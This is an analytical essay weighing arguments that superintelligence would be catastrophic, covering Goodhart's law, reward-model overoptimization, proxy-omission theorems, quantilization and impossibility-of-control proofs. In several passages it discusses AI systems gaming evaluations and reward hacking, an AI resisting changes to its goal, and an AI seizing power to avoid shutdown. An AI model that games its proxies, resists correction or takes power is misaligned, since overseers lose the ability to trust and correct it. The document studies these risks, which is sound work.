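Pessimists have a general reason to expect that good results with today's AI won't carry over to superintelligence. An AI that behaves well now may have a goal that only roughly matches what people want, and a more capable system would be better at finding the cases where the two differ. A proxy is a measurable target that a system is optimized for in place of what people want. For example, human ratings of an AI's answers stand in for the quality of the answers.

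Suppose one plan in a million gets an extremely high score for a reason nobody intended. An AI that considers a hundred random plans will almost certainly never come across one of these. If it considers n plans, the chance that it finds at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

If one plan in a million has a flaw that makes it score higher than any sound plan, an AI that considers a million random plans has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one flawed plan. With ten million plans, the chance is 99.995 percent, so an AI that always carries out the highest-scoring plan will almost always carry out a flawed one. This near-certainty follows from arithmetic, but only if the AI really searches this way. Near-certainty of catastrophe also requires the flawed plan to be deadly.

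### Goodhart's law and computer security

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns in the economy tend to break down when a government tries to use them for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law more broadly, saying that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. For example, a school judged by test scores may teach pupils to pass the test and little else.

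David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this can happen, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, apply them to AI systems trained on human preferences:

- In regressional Goodhart, the proxy contains random error, so the highest scores are partly luck.
- In extremal Goodhart, the proxy works in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. Longer answers may be better up to a point, and an AI that has learned "longer is better" will go past it.
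- In causal Goodhart, the proxy goes along with quality without causing it. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.
- In adversarial Goodhart, the AI deliberately manipulates the proxy.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how the extreme cases arise. Early in training, high scores usually mean good answers. Strong optimization then pushes the AI towards unusual answers that are rare in the scoring system's training data.

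Yudkowsky has long compared AI alignment to computer security. A program might reserve space for a name of up to 100 letters and work for years because nobody's name is longer. Then an attacker types 10,000 letters, the extra ones overwrite other parts of the computer's memory, and the attacker takes control. Testing the program on ordinary names would never have revealed the flaw. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to put the same kind of pressure on its goals and safeguards, even if it has no wish to harm anyone, because the best-scoring plan may be one that no tester thought of. He therefore wants safety to rest on a few well-understood assumptions instead of a list of blocked attacks.

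The comparison with computer security explains why passing many tests is weak evidence of safety against a determined search. But banks and hospitals run on software full of undiscovered flaws, and most get through most years without a disaster. Attackers find only some of the flaws, and programmers repair the damage afterwards. Yudkowsky answers that nobody can repair anything after a first failure that kills everyone. The comparison also assumes that the AI searches for extreme plans as persistently as an attacker searches for flaws. Whether it does depends on how people build and use it.

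### When picking the highest score works

An imperfect proxy doesn't always lead to bad results. Suppose an AI chooses among candidate plans whose true value follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The proxy score is the true value plus an independent error, which also follows a bell curve around 0, with a variance of 1/9. Then:

expected true value = proxy score × variance of value / (variance of value + variance of error)

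The fraction is 1 / (1 + 1/9), or 0.9, so a plan with a proxy score of t has an expected true value of 0.9t. A score of 2 means an expected value of 1.8, and a score of 10 means 9, so a higher score is always better. Gao and colleagues point out that if this were the only kind of error, more optimization would always help.

A rare loophole changes this. Suppose the proxy scores every candidate correctly, except that one in a million, chosen regardless of its true value, gets ten extra points. The AI picks at random from all candidates above some minimum score.

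| Minimum score | Share of passing candidates with the loophole | Average true value of passing candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.07% | 3.3 |
| 4 | 3% | 4.1 |
| 5 | 78% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 99.9% | 0.01 |
| 12 | almost 100% | 2.4 |

Up to a minimum score of 4, the loophole hardly matters. At 6, nearly all passing candidates have it, and on average they are no better than candidates picked at random. Pessimists worry about exactly this situation, in which someone who tested the system at 3 and 4 would have seen only improvement.

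But at a minimum score of 12, the average has risen again, because every passing candidate has the loophole and also needs a true value of at least 2. The average can stay low however high the minimum score only if there are always bigger loopholes to find and the bigger ones don't become rare too quickly.

Statisticians call an error heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a single day can matter more than years of ordinary trading. Human height, by contrast, is light-tailed, and nobody is ten times as tall as average.

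Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of the selected candidates returns to the average for all candidates as the required score rises. A very high score then almost always comes from one huge error. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value rises without limit.

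This reassuring result depends on the error being independent of true value. In an example like one in the paper, true value has a variance of 1, and the error is zero for every candidate whose true value is above 1 or below −1. The remaining, mediocre candidates have errors that average zero, with a standard deviation of 2. To score 10, an excellent candidate needs a true value 10 standard deviations above average, which is almost impossible. A mediocre candidate needs an error only about 5 standard deviations above average. Nearly all the highest scorers are therefore mediocre, even though the errors are light-tailed and the proxy is right on average at every level of true value.

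Optimizing a proxy can also make results worse than average. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. In an example of the strong form from *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), the proxy's largest errors tend to occur where the true value is lowest. To predict how a proxy will fail, a pessimist therefore has to know both how large its errors can get and how they relate to what people want.

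### Goals that leave something out

A proxy can also ignore something people value. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with several attributes. People always prefer more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. A robot keeps increasing a proxy that covers only some of the attributes until the proxy is as high as it can go.

Their example is a system that recommends posts to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can't add up to more than 100. The designers tell the system to increase only revenue and engagement quality, because the other two are harder to measure. The numbers below assume that no attribute can fall below zero.

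| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

At first the system does what its designers hoped. Past the point where the overall outcome is best, it keeps shifting resources from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement quality, although each further gain is worth less than the loss.

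Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its proxy will be at its lowest possible level. For their second theorem, they assume that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either physically impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each extra unit of an attribute brings less benefit or takes more resources. Then, for any level of value, however terrible, the robot will end up below it if some missing attribute can fall far enough. This holds whichever attributes the proxy includes, as long as at least one is missing.

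This theorem comes closest to the pessimists' claim, because a small omission leads to an unlimited loss. But in the example the total fell only from 16 to 14.1, since diversity and well-being couldn't go below zero. To infer extinction from the theorem, a pessimist has to argue that human survival, or something it depends on, is among the missing attributes, and that the AI has enough power to drive that attribute to its minimum.

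*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues that some gaming is inevitable whenever an evaluation measures fewer things than people care about. It builds on the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. Yet companies have always rewarded people on incomplete measures, and most survive the distortion. A pessimist can reply that no employee is more powerful than the rest of the company combined, but then the danger depends on the AI's power as well as the gap in its goal.

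### What experiments have found

Gao and colleagues studied how this works in practice using reward models, which are AI systems trained on people's comparisons of answers to predict which answers people prefer. Developers then use a reward model's scores to train a chatbot. Because asking people about every answer would have been expensive, the researchers used one large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its ratings, optimized a chatbot to score well on the smaller models, and used the large one to evaluate the results.

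They measured how far optimization had moved the chatbot from its original behavior with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P is the new distribution of answers and Q the original one, it is:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

The simplest method of optimization is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score, which gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. The other method is reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the chatbot itself to earn higher scores. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the large model's score R, measured from the starting level, followed these curves:

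best of n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the smaller reward model. Both curves rise, peak and then fall. The gain drops to zero at twice the distance of the peak under the first formula, and at about 2.7 times that distance under the second. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

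True quality fell while the proxy score kept rising, which supports the pessimists. But larger reward models and more data reduced the problem, and making the chatbot five times larger didn't worsen it. True quality peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between the two scores was almost the same. If a more capable system always exploited its proxy harder, the gap should have grown. However, the researchers compared only two sizes of chatbot, neither able to manipulate its evaluator deliberately, and they warn that the curves may not hold for systems that can.

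*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a 2024 follow-up, found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a chatbot on preferences without a separate reward model.

Developers often try to prevent the fall by penalizing a chatbot for moving too far from its original behavior. Kwa and colleagues show that this can fail if errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original chatbot gives a certain answer once in a trillion tries, and that answer earns a million undeserved points. If the trained chatbot gives it once in 10,000 tries, its average score rises by 100 points. The KL divergence, which measures how far the chatbot has moved, is only about 0.002. That is roughly a hundredth of the divergence from generating two answers and keeping the better one. The penalty is therefore very small, and users hardly benefit because the other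 9,999 answers are as before.

They then examined two publicly available reward models, whose scores looked light-tailed, and searched for text that would get undeservedly high scores. If a chatbot used the best text they found in 1 percent of its answers, its average score would rise by only a few hundredths of a point, at a KL divergence of about 13. With the same divergence, it could choose the best of more than a million ordinary answers. They could test only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, so others may get even higher undeserved scores. They suggest that quality fell in Gao and colleagues' experiment because the errors weren't independent of quality.

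Recent work has added the amount of human feedback to the picture. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that, in a simplified model, the gain in true quality can't exceed:

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ measures how much answers differ in quality, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given question. The paper's experiments with reward models closely fit a curve of this shape. Once K is larger than the logarithm, more optimization can't raise the limit, and more data raises it very slowly. Ignoring p and the smaller constants, someone with 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion to double the possible gain.

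So people can't make up for thin feedback by optimizing harder, and a developer who tries may do damage. This limit on improvement doesn't imply disaster, but *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a stronger conclusion. As Aouad and colleagues summarize it, an agent that optimizes over a large enough set of outcomes produces a catastrophic one with high probability. How well that result applies to real AI depends on whether real systems choose among outcomes as freely as the agent in the model does.

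### From lost value to catastrophe

The name "catastrophic Goodhart" is misleading in this debate because it refers to optimization that produces no benefit, rather than to an AI that kills people. Kwa and colleagues use it for cases in which the proxy score rises without limit while the true value is no better than if nobody had optimized.

To argue that lost value would also mean extinction, pessimists return to their argument that an AI pursuing almost any goal to extremes would take the resources people need to live. This is plausible if the goal can absorb unlimited resources and gives no weight to human survival. It's less clear if the goal gives people some weight, or if the AI can fully achieve it with few resources.

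The theorems also describe the limit of endless optimization, but physics bounds any real search. A superintelligence could still cause extinction long before reaching that bound. Choosing the best of 60,000 answers, as in the experiments, is very weak optimization compared with reorganizing the planet, so neither the theorems nor the experiments show what happens at levels of optimization between these extremes.

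This argument depends on three claims: a superintelligence will push some goal to extremes, the extreme will be deadly for humans, and nobody will limit or correct the system in time. To put catastrophe above 90 percent, a pessimist has to give the claims an average probability of about 96.5 percent each, assuming the earlier ones are true. Someone who gives them 80, 90 and 80 percent gets about 58 percent.

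In several reported cases in 2026, AI agents gamed their evaluations. This is some evidence that capable systems will look for ways to score well without doing the intended task. The cases bear mostly on the first claim, because a system can cheat on a test without having a goal it would pursue at the expense of everything else.

### Can people limit the optimization?

In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed an AI that starts from a set of fairly safe actions, such as those a person might take, and chooses at random from the best-scoring 1 percent instead of picking the action with the highest score. This makes any kind of bad action at most 100 times as likely as it was in the original set. If one action in a billion was disastrous, the AI's risk is at most one in ten million per choice. In the loophole example, picking from the top 0.1 percent of candidates gives a large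 improvement, and only one pick in a thousand has the loophole.

Pessimists reply that small risks add up over many choices. If each choice carries a risk of one in ten million, a million independent choices carry a risk of almost 10 percent. An AI restricted to actions a person might take may also be unable to do the work people want a superintelligence for. And even if one company accepts the restriction, a competitor may not. These are good objections to relying on the method alone, but the last one depends on how likely companies and governments are to cooperate, which the mathematics of optimization has no bearing on.

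People can also change the proxy while the AI is working. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular updates can guarantee improvement if people know which attributes matter most at each moment, and if the AI wastes nothing and doesn't change the world faster than they can react. In the recommendation example, people would stop the AI when all four attributes reached 5. An AI that left every unmentioned attribute unchanged could also safely improve the others, but nobody knows how to specify this when the list of unmentioned attributes is long and unknown.

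Gao and colleagues' formula gives a rough idea of how much updating could help. If developers collect fresh feedback in k equal rounds, and α and β stay the same, then:

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Under this formula, ten rounds make the peak ten times as high and move it ten times as far away. The researchers expect this to hold only up to some number of rounds.

A superintelligence could break these conditions by acting too fast or by preventing people from changing its goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that their solution depends on people keeping the ability to intervene. Pessimists expect an AI to resist changes to its goal, since it would achieve less of its present goal if people replaced that goal. If they are right, updating the goal works only for AI too weak to resist or AI that developers have successfully trained to accept correction.

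Another method is to cap the score, so that no loophole is worth very much. Kwa and colleagues note that their result doesn't hold under a cap, but that a cap can cause other mistakes. For example, a stock-trading AI with a capped score would have no more reason to avoid a ruinous loss than an ordinary bad one.

### How exact does alignment have to be?

Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that human value is fragile, meaning that leaving out one component could ruin the future, much as one wrong digit in a phone number connects you to a stranger. For instance, an AI that cared about everything people value except novelty might repeat a single perfect experience forever.

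In 2022 Katja Grace, the AI Impacts survey paper's lead author, doubted that small alignment flaws would lead to near-certain failure. She pointed out that AI can produce realistic human faces, noses included, although nobody ever wrote down what a face is. An AI might learn human values just as well from examples, and small differences between its values and ours might then do little harm.

A pessimist can answer that those systems produce typical faces, whereas the image that a face-recognition program rates most highly may look nothing like a person. Grace's example is therefore reassuring only if a superintelligence will do roughly what good people typically do, rather than push its idea of goodness to the maximum. Today's chatbots learn partly by imitating people and partly by earning high scores, so they don't show which a superintelligence will do.

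No two people have exactly the same values. Joe Carlsmith argued in a 2024 essay that if values are fragile, meaning that a slight difference becomes a disaster once somebody optimizes hard enough, then each of us should fear a future run by almost any other person nearly as much as one run by AI. Most people don't believe that. Yudkowsky's answer is that humans share the same kind of brain and might largely agree after enough reflection, while an AI doesn't share that common ground. This is a reason to expect larger differences with AI, but it also implies that some differences are harmless, and nobody knows where harmless differences end and disastrous ones begin.

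The philosopher William MacAskill made a related objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He thinks today's systems are misaligned, but not catastrophically, and that an AI with somewhat wrong goals might not try to take over. If it disliked risk, for example, it might prefer a safe deal with humans to a gamble on seizing power. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at roughly 1 to 10 percent.

Rob Bensinger replied that imperfection matters because a more capable AI has more options. A person may be honest for years because nobody has offered a large enough bribe. An AI's mixture of goals may lead to good behavior with the options it has now, but to very bad behavior once it can do things its makers never considered. He added that taking power might be the safer choice for an AI that dislikes risk, since humans could otherwise shut it down or build a rival. Yudkowsky no longer expects AI to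 come as close to human values as his example about novelty implies. He thinks training gets some parts of a goal roughly right in familiar situations, while the outcome the AI would like best is completely different from what its makers intended.

Bensinger's reply shows how a small flaw could grow, but not how often it would grow into a catastrophe. He says that present alignment work is relevant but insufficient, and MacAskill asks how anyone can be so confident that it is insufficient, especially if later AI systems help with it. Researchers could test part of Bensinger's argument by giving models of increasing ability the same training and the same new options, and measuring how much worse their choices get. If the harm rose steeply with ability, and kept rising after developers corrected the flaws they could find, pessimists could extrapolate from that trend. The closest test so far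 is Gao and colleagues' comparison of two chatbots, in which the larger one exploited its proxy no more than the smaller one.

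## Could a proof that control is impossible settle the matter?

The arguments so far depend on evidence that people can dispute, such as how closely AI training resembles evolution. A mathematical proof seems to avoid this problem, since nobody needs an experiment to know that there is no largest prime number. If somebody could prove just as firmly that humans can't control a superintelligence, pessimists might not need the disputed evidence. Roman Yampolskiy, who gives the highest estimates, thinks such proofs exist.

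### Yampolskiy's case

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) draws on control theory, logic, computer science and other fields to argue that people can't fully predict, explain or control advanced AI.

His proof about prediction works by contradiction. If you could predict all of a superintelligence's decisions, you could make the same decisions yourself, so you would be as smart as it is. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict all of its decisions. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) limits the claim to specific actions, so people can still predict a lot. For instance, Stockfish's opponents can predict that they will lose. If we could predict nothing about a superintelligence, we couldn't predict that it would kill us.

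Yampolskiy also argues that people can't fully understand a completely accurate explanation of some of an advanced AI's decisions.

Yampolskiy imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it drives to a gym without waiting for an order, because exercise would be good for the passenger. He argues that none of these types of control guarantees both safety and control.

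He offers a paradox as an argument against explicit control. If you order an AI to "Disobey!", it disobeys you no matter what it does. That is true, but no person can carry out this order either, and that puts nobody in danger. The paradox proves only that nothing can obey every possible order.

Yampolskiy's objection that delegated control leaves humans with no control at all is more serious, because permanent rule by a superintelligence can itself count as an AI catastrophe. But his 99.9 percent is an estimate of extinction, and he writes that loss of control "doesn't necessarily mean existential risk". He also thinks people could trade some of an AI's capability for some control, and that the resulting system could be very beneficial with only limited risk.

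In a 2024 interview, Roman Yampolskiy explained why he puts the probability of AI catastrophe close to 100 percent. He compared controlling superintelligence to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he considers as impossible as perpetual motion (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*). He said developers would have to create the most complex software ever without bugs on the first try, and it would have to stay that way for a hundred years or more. Fridman objected that there is a big leap from an AI doing something unintended to an AI destroying civilization. Yampolskiy replied that the damage grows with the system's capabilities.

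He is almost certainly right that software this complex will have bugs, but his conclusion also requires at least one of them to be fatal. Suppose a superintelligence has 1,000 independent bugs over a century. If each has a one in a thousand chance of killing everyone, the total risk is about 63 percent, but if the chance is one in a million, the total is only 0.1 percent. His impossibility results don't establish which of these figures is more realistic.

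### The halting problem

The most rigorous argument of this kind starts from a famous result about whether computer programs finish or run forever. A program that counts up from 1 and stops at 100 will finish, while one that counts up from 1 until it reaches a negative number will run forever. For other programs, it is hard to tell. Mathematicians suspect that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is 3 + 7, but nobody has proved it. A program that checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stops at the first exception, will finish only if they are wrong.

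The halting problem is to find one method that can tell whether any given program will finish on any given input. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that there is no such method. Suppose a checker were always right. A programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the checker's answer. If the answer is "finishes", the program runs forever, and if the answer is "runs forever", it stops. The checker is wrong either way, so no checker can always be right.

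*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that nobody can build a harm checker that can tell, for every program, whether it will harm humans. Suppose such a checker existed. For any program T, we could write a new program that first runs T in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then carries out a harmful instruction. The new program would harm people if and only if T finishes. Checking it for harm would therefore tell us whether T finishes, and Turing proved that no method can do this for every program.

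To apply this to a superintelligence, they assume that it can run any program and that its programming language includes an instruction that harms people. They conclude that total containment is impossible, because no method can always decide when to stop such a machine.

### From every program to one program

Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that engineers want to know about particular programs. They point out that we can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no method can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Likewise, anyone can see what a program will do if it only prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Yampolskiy, who discussed an earlier version of the harm proof, also notes that it covers only arbitrary programs, and he accepts that people can fully verify a program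 that plays tic-tac-toe.

People also verify more useful software. In *Proving Program Termination*, Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko change the problem slightly by allowing a tool to answer "unknown", as long as its definite answers are never wrong. Their *Termination Proofs for Systems Code* describes a tool that can handle more than 20,000 lines of code. They tried it on device drivers, the programs that let a computer work with hardware such as printers.

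Alfonseca and colleagues answer that such techniques work only for very restricted programs, such as those for scheduling trains, while a superintelligence would take the state of the whole world as its input. This is a good reason to expect verification to be extremely hard. Another difficulty is that nobody can define "harms humans" as exactly as engineers can define "finishes". Neither difficulty proves that nobody could ever verify a particular superintelligence.

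Engineers might also design an AI so that it can't run arbitrary programs. The CSER researchers think even an AI that surpasses humans at everything we routinely do wouldn't need that ability. They add that complex programs can still have unintended consequences, which they consider a great potential source of risk.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI from parts already proved safe. An earlier version, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), explains that an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of calculation and then stops, so in principle someone could check its answer to every possible input. But even a 300-bit input has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter that checks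 each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. This requires a program that can recognize harmful outputs, and writing one is a large part of the alignment problem. The guarantee can also fail if the network runs in a loop, as AI agents do, unless engineers ensure that the loop ends.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that no algorithm can always tell whether a safe AI that rewrites itself will still be safe after its next change. It adds that a supervising AI wouldn't solve this, because the supervisor would have to be just as general and would need a supervisor of its own. The paper accepts that people may be able to verify one fixed system at one moment.

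His result also concerns a whole class of systems. A company could refuse to let its AI rewrite itself, or demand a safety proof for each change. He thinks such restrictions would make the AI less general, and he may be right. A competitor might then gain an advantage by dropping them, but the danger would come from competition, and people could reduce that danger by agreement.

Gumbau Mezquita also points out that an AI can be safe even if nobody can prove it. So a proof that nobody can verify whether an AI is safe would establish a limit on what people can know, but not what the AI will do.

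### From imperfect control to catastrophe

Alfonseca and colleagues draw a modest practical conclusion, that people will at best have to accept "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. An error rate of one in a trillion would fit that description and would hardly make catastrophe likely.

The 2016 preprint of *Superintelligence cannot be contained* notes that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't set off a nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day without worrying about it. It leaves open whether anyone could be as relaxed about a superintelligence, and says that computability theory can't settle this.

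Yudkowsky, quoted by Yampolskiy, says a relevant impossibility proof could show, for example, that an AI can't change itself many times while keeping its goals stable and its total probability of failure low. That is much stronger than proving that the probability of failure can't be zero, and none of these theorems establishes it. Yudkowsky also distinguishes a mathematical proof of impossibility from "I can't see any way to do that", and says he has only ever meant the latter.

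Some people accept that complete control is impossible but don't conclude that we are doomed. Sawsan Haider, for example, takes this impossibility as a reason to spend resources on something other than complete containment.

### Small risks over a long time

Yampolskiy thinks that for a danger this large there is "no such thing as partial safety". A pessimist can defend this by pointing out that small risks add up. If the risk of catastrophe is 1 percent a year, the chance of catastrophe within a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Within 230 years, it is about 90 percent. Any constant risk above zero makes catastrophe practically certain over a long enough period.

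This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks a low yearly risk is automatically acceptable. But the yearly risk has to be about 2.3 percent to make catastrophe 90 percent likely within a century, and about 6.7 percent to reach Yampolskiy's 99.9 percent.

The risk may also change over time. If rₜ is the risk in year t for a world that has survived until then, the chance of surviving n years is:

(1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

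As long as no single year makes catastrophe certain, the chance of surviving forever is above zero exactly when the yearly risks add up to a finite total. For example, if the risk is 1 percent in the first year and halves every year after, the yearly risks add up to 2 percent. The chance of a catastrophe ever happening is then at most 2 percent, even though every year carries some risk.

| Yearly risk | Catastrophe within 100 years | Catastrophe ever |
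|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 63% | 100% |
| 1%, then 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4% and so on | 5% | 100% |
| 1% at first, shrinking smoothly by half every ten years | 14% | 14% |
| 1% at first, halving every year | 2% | 2% |

In the second row, the risk falls so slowly that catastrophe is still certain in the long run, although it takes more than 10⁹⁹ years to become 90 percent likely. Even if the yearly risk halves every ten years, the total risk of catastrophe still reaches 90 percent when the first year's risk is about 15 percent.

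The risk may fall as engineers learn from failures that people survive, and an aligned superintelligence might help guard against later ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that technological progress can lower existential risk by speeding up technical solutions and by making people richer and so more willing to pay for safety. In an earlier version, however, Aschenbrenner warned that an eventual catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk grows strongly with the size of the economy and the returns to research shrink quickly.

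In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Yampolskiy agreed that defenders can keep up for a while, but he thinks AI will keep improving until the gap in intelligence is too big. The halting problem doesn't settle whether he is right, because that depends on how fast defenses improve compared with the AI they have to contain.

Uncertainty about the yearly risk also lowers the long-run probability of catastrophe. Someone who says "1 percent a year" might mean that there is an even chance that the risk is 2 percent every year and an even chance that it is zero. The probability of catastrophe within a century is then about 43 percent, compared with 63 percent if the risk is known to be 1 percent every year, and it never exceeds 50 percent over any period. Each year without a catastrophe is evidence that the risk is zero.

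### The premises of a proof

A valid proof guarantees its conclusion only if its premises are true. Euclid proved that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, and his proof is still valid. But general relativity implies that the angles of a triangle formed by light rays around the Sun would add up to slightly more, because space there doesn't quite fit Euclid's premises. Turing's theorem also relies on an idealization, since his machines have unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in principle you could work out whether any given program on it will finish. In practice this is hopeless, because even a million bits of memory have 2^1,000,000 possible states.

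A pessimist needs at least four premises to turn an impossibility theorem into a forecast of catastrophe. Somebody must build a superintelligence to which the theorem applies. Human control of it must actually fail, not merely be impossible to guarantee. The failure must be catastrophic, and it must happen within the period of the forecast. If each premise is 95 percent likely given the ones before it, the probability that all four are true is about 81 percent. If there is also a 30 percent chance of catastrophe when any premise is false, the total is about 87 percent, still short of near-certainty even though the mathematics is beyond doubt. To reach 90 percent, she has to be about 96 percent sure of each premise. She can justify that confidence only with evidence about AI training, human competence and the power of a superintelligence, the same disputed evidence that the proof seemed to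 make unnecessary.
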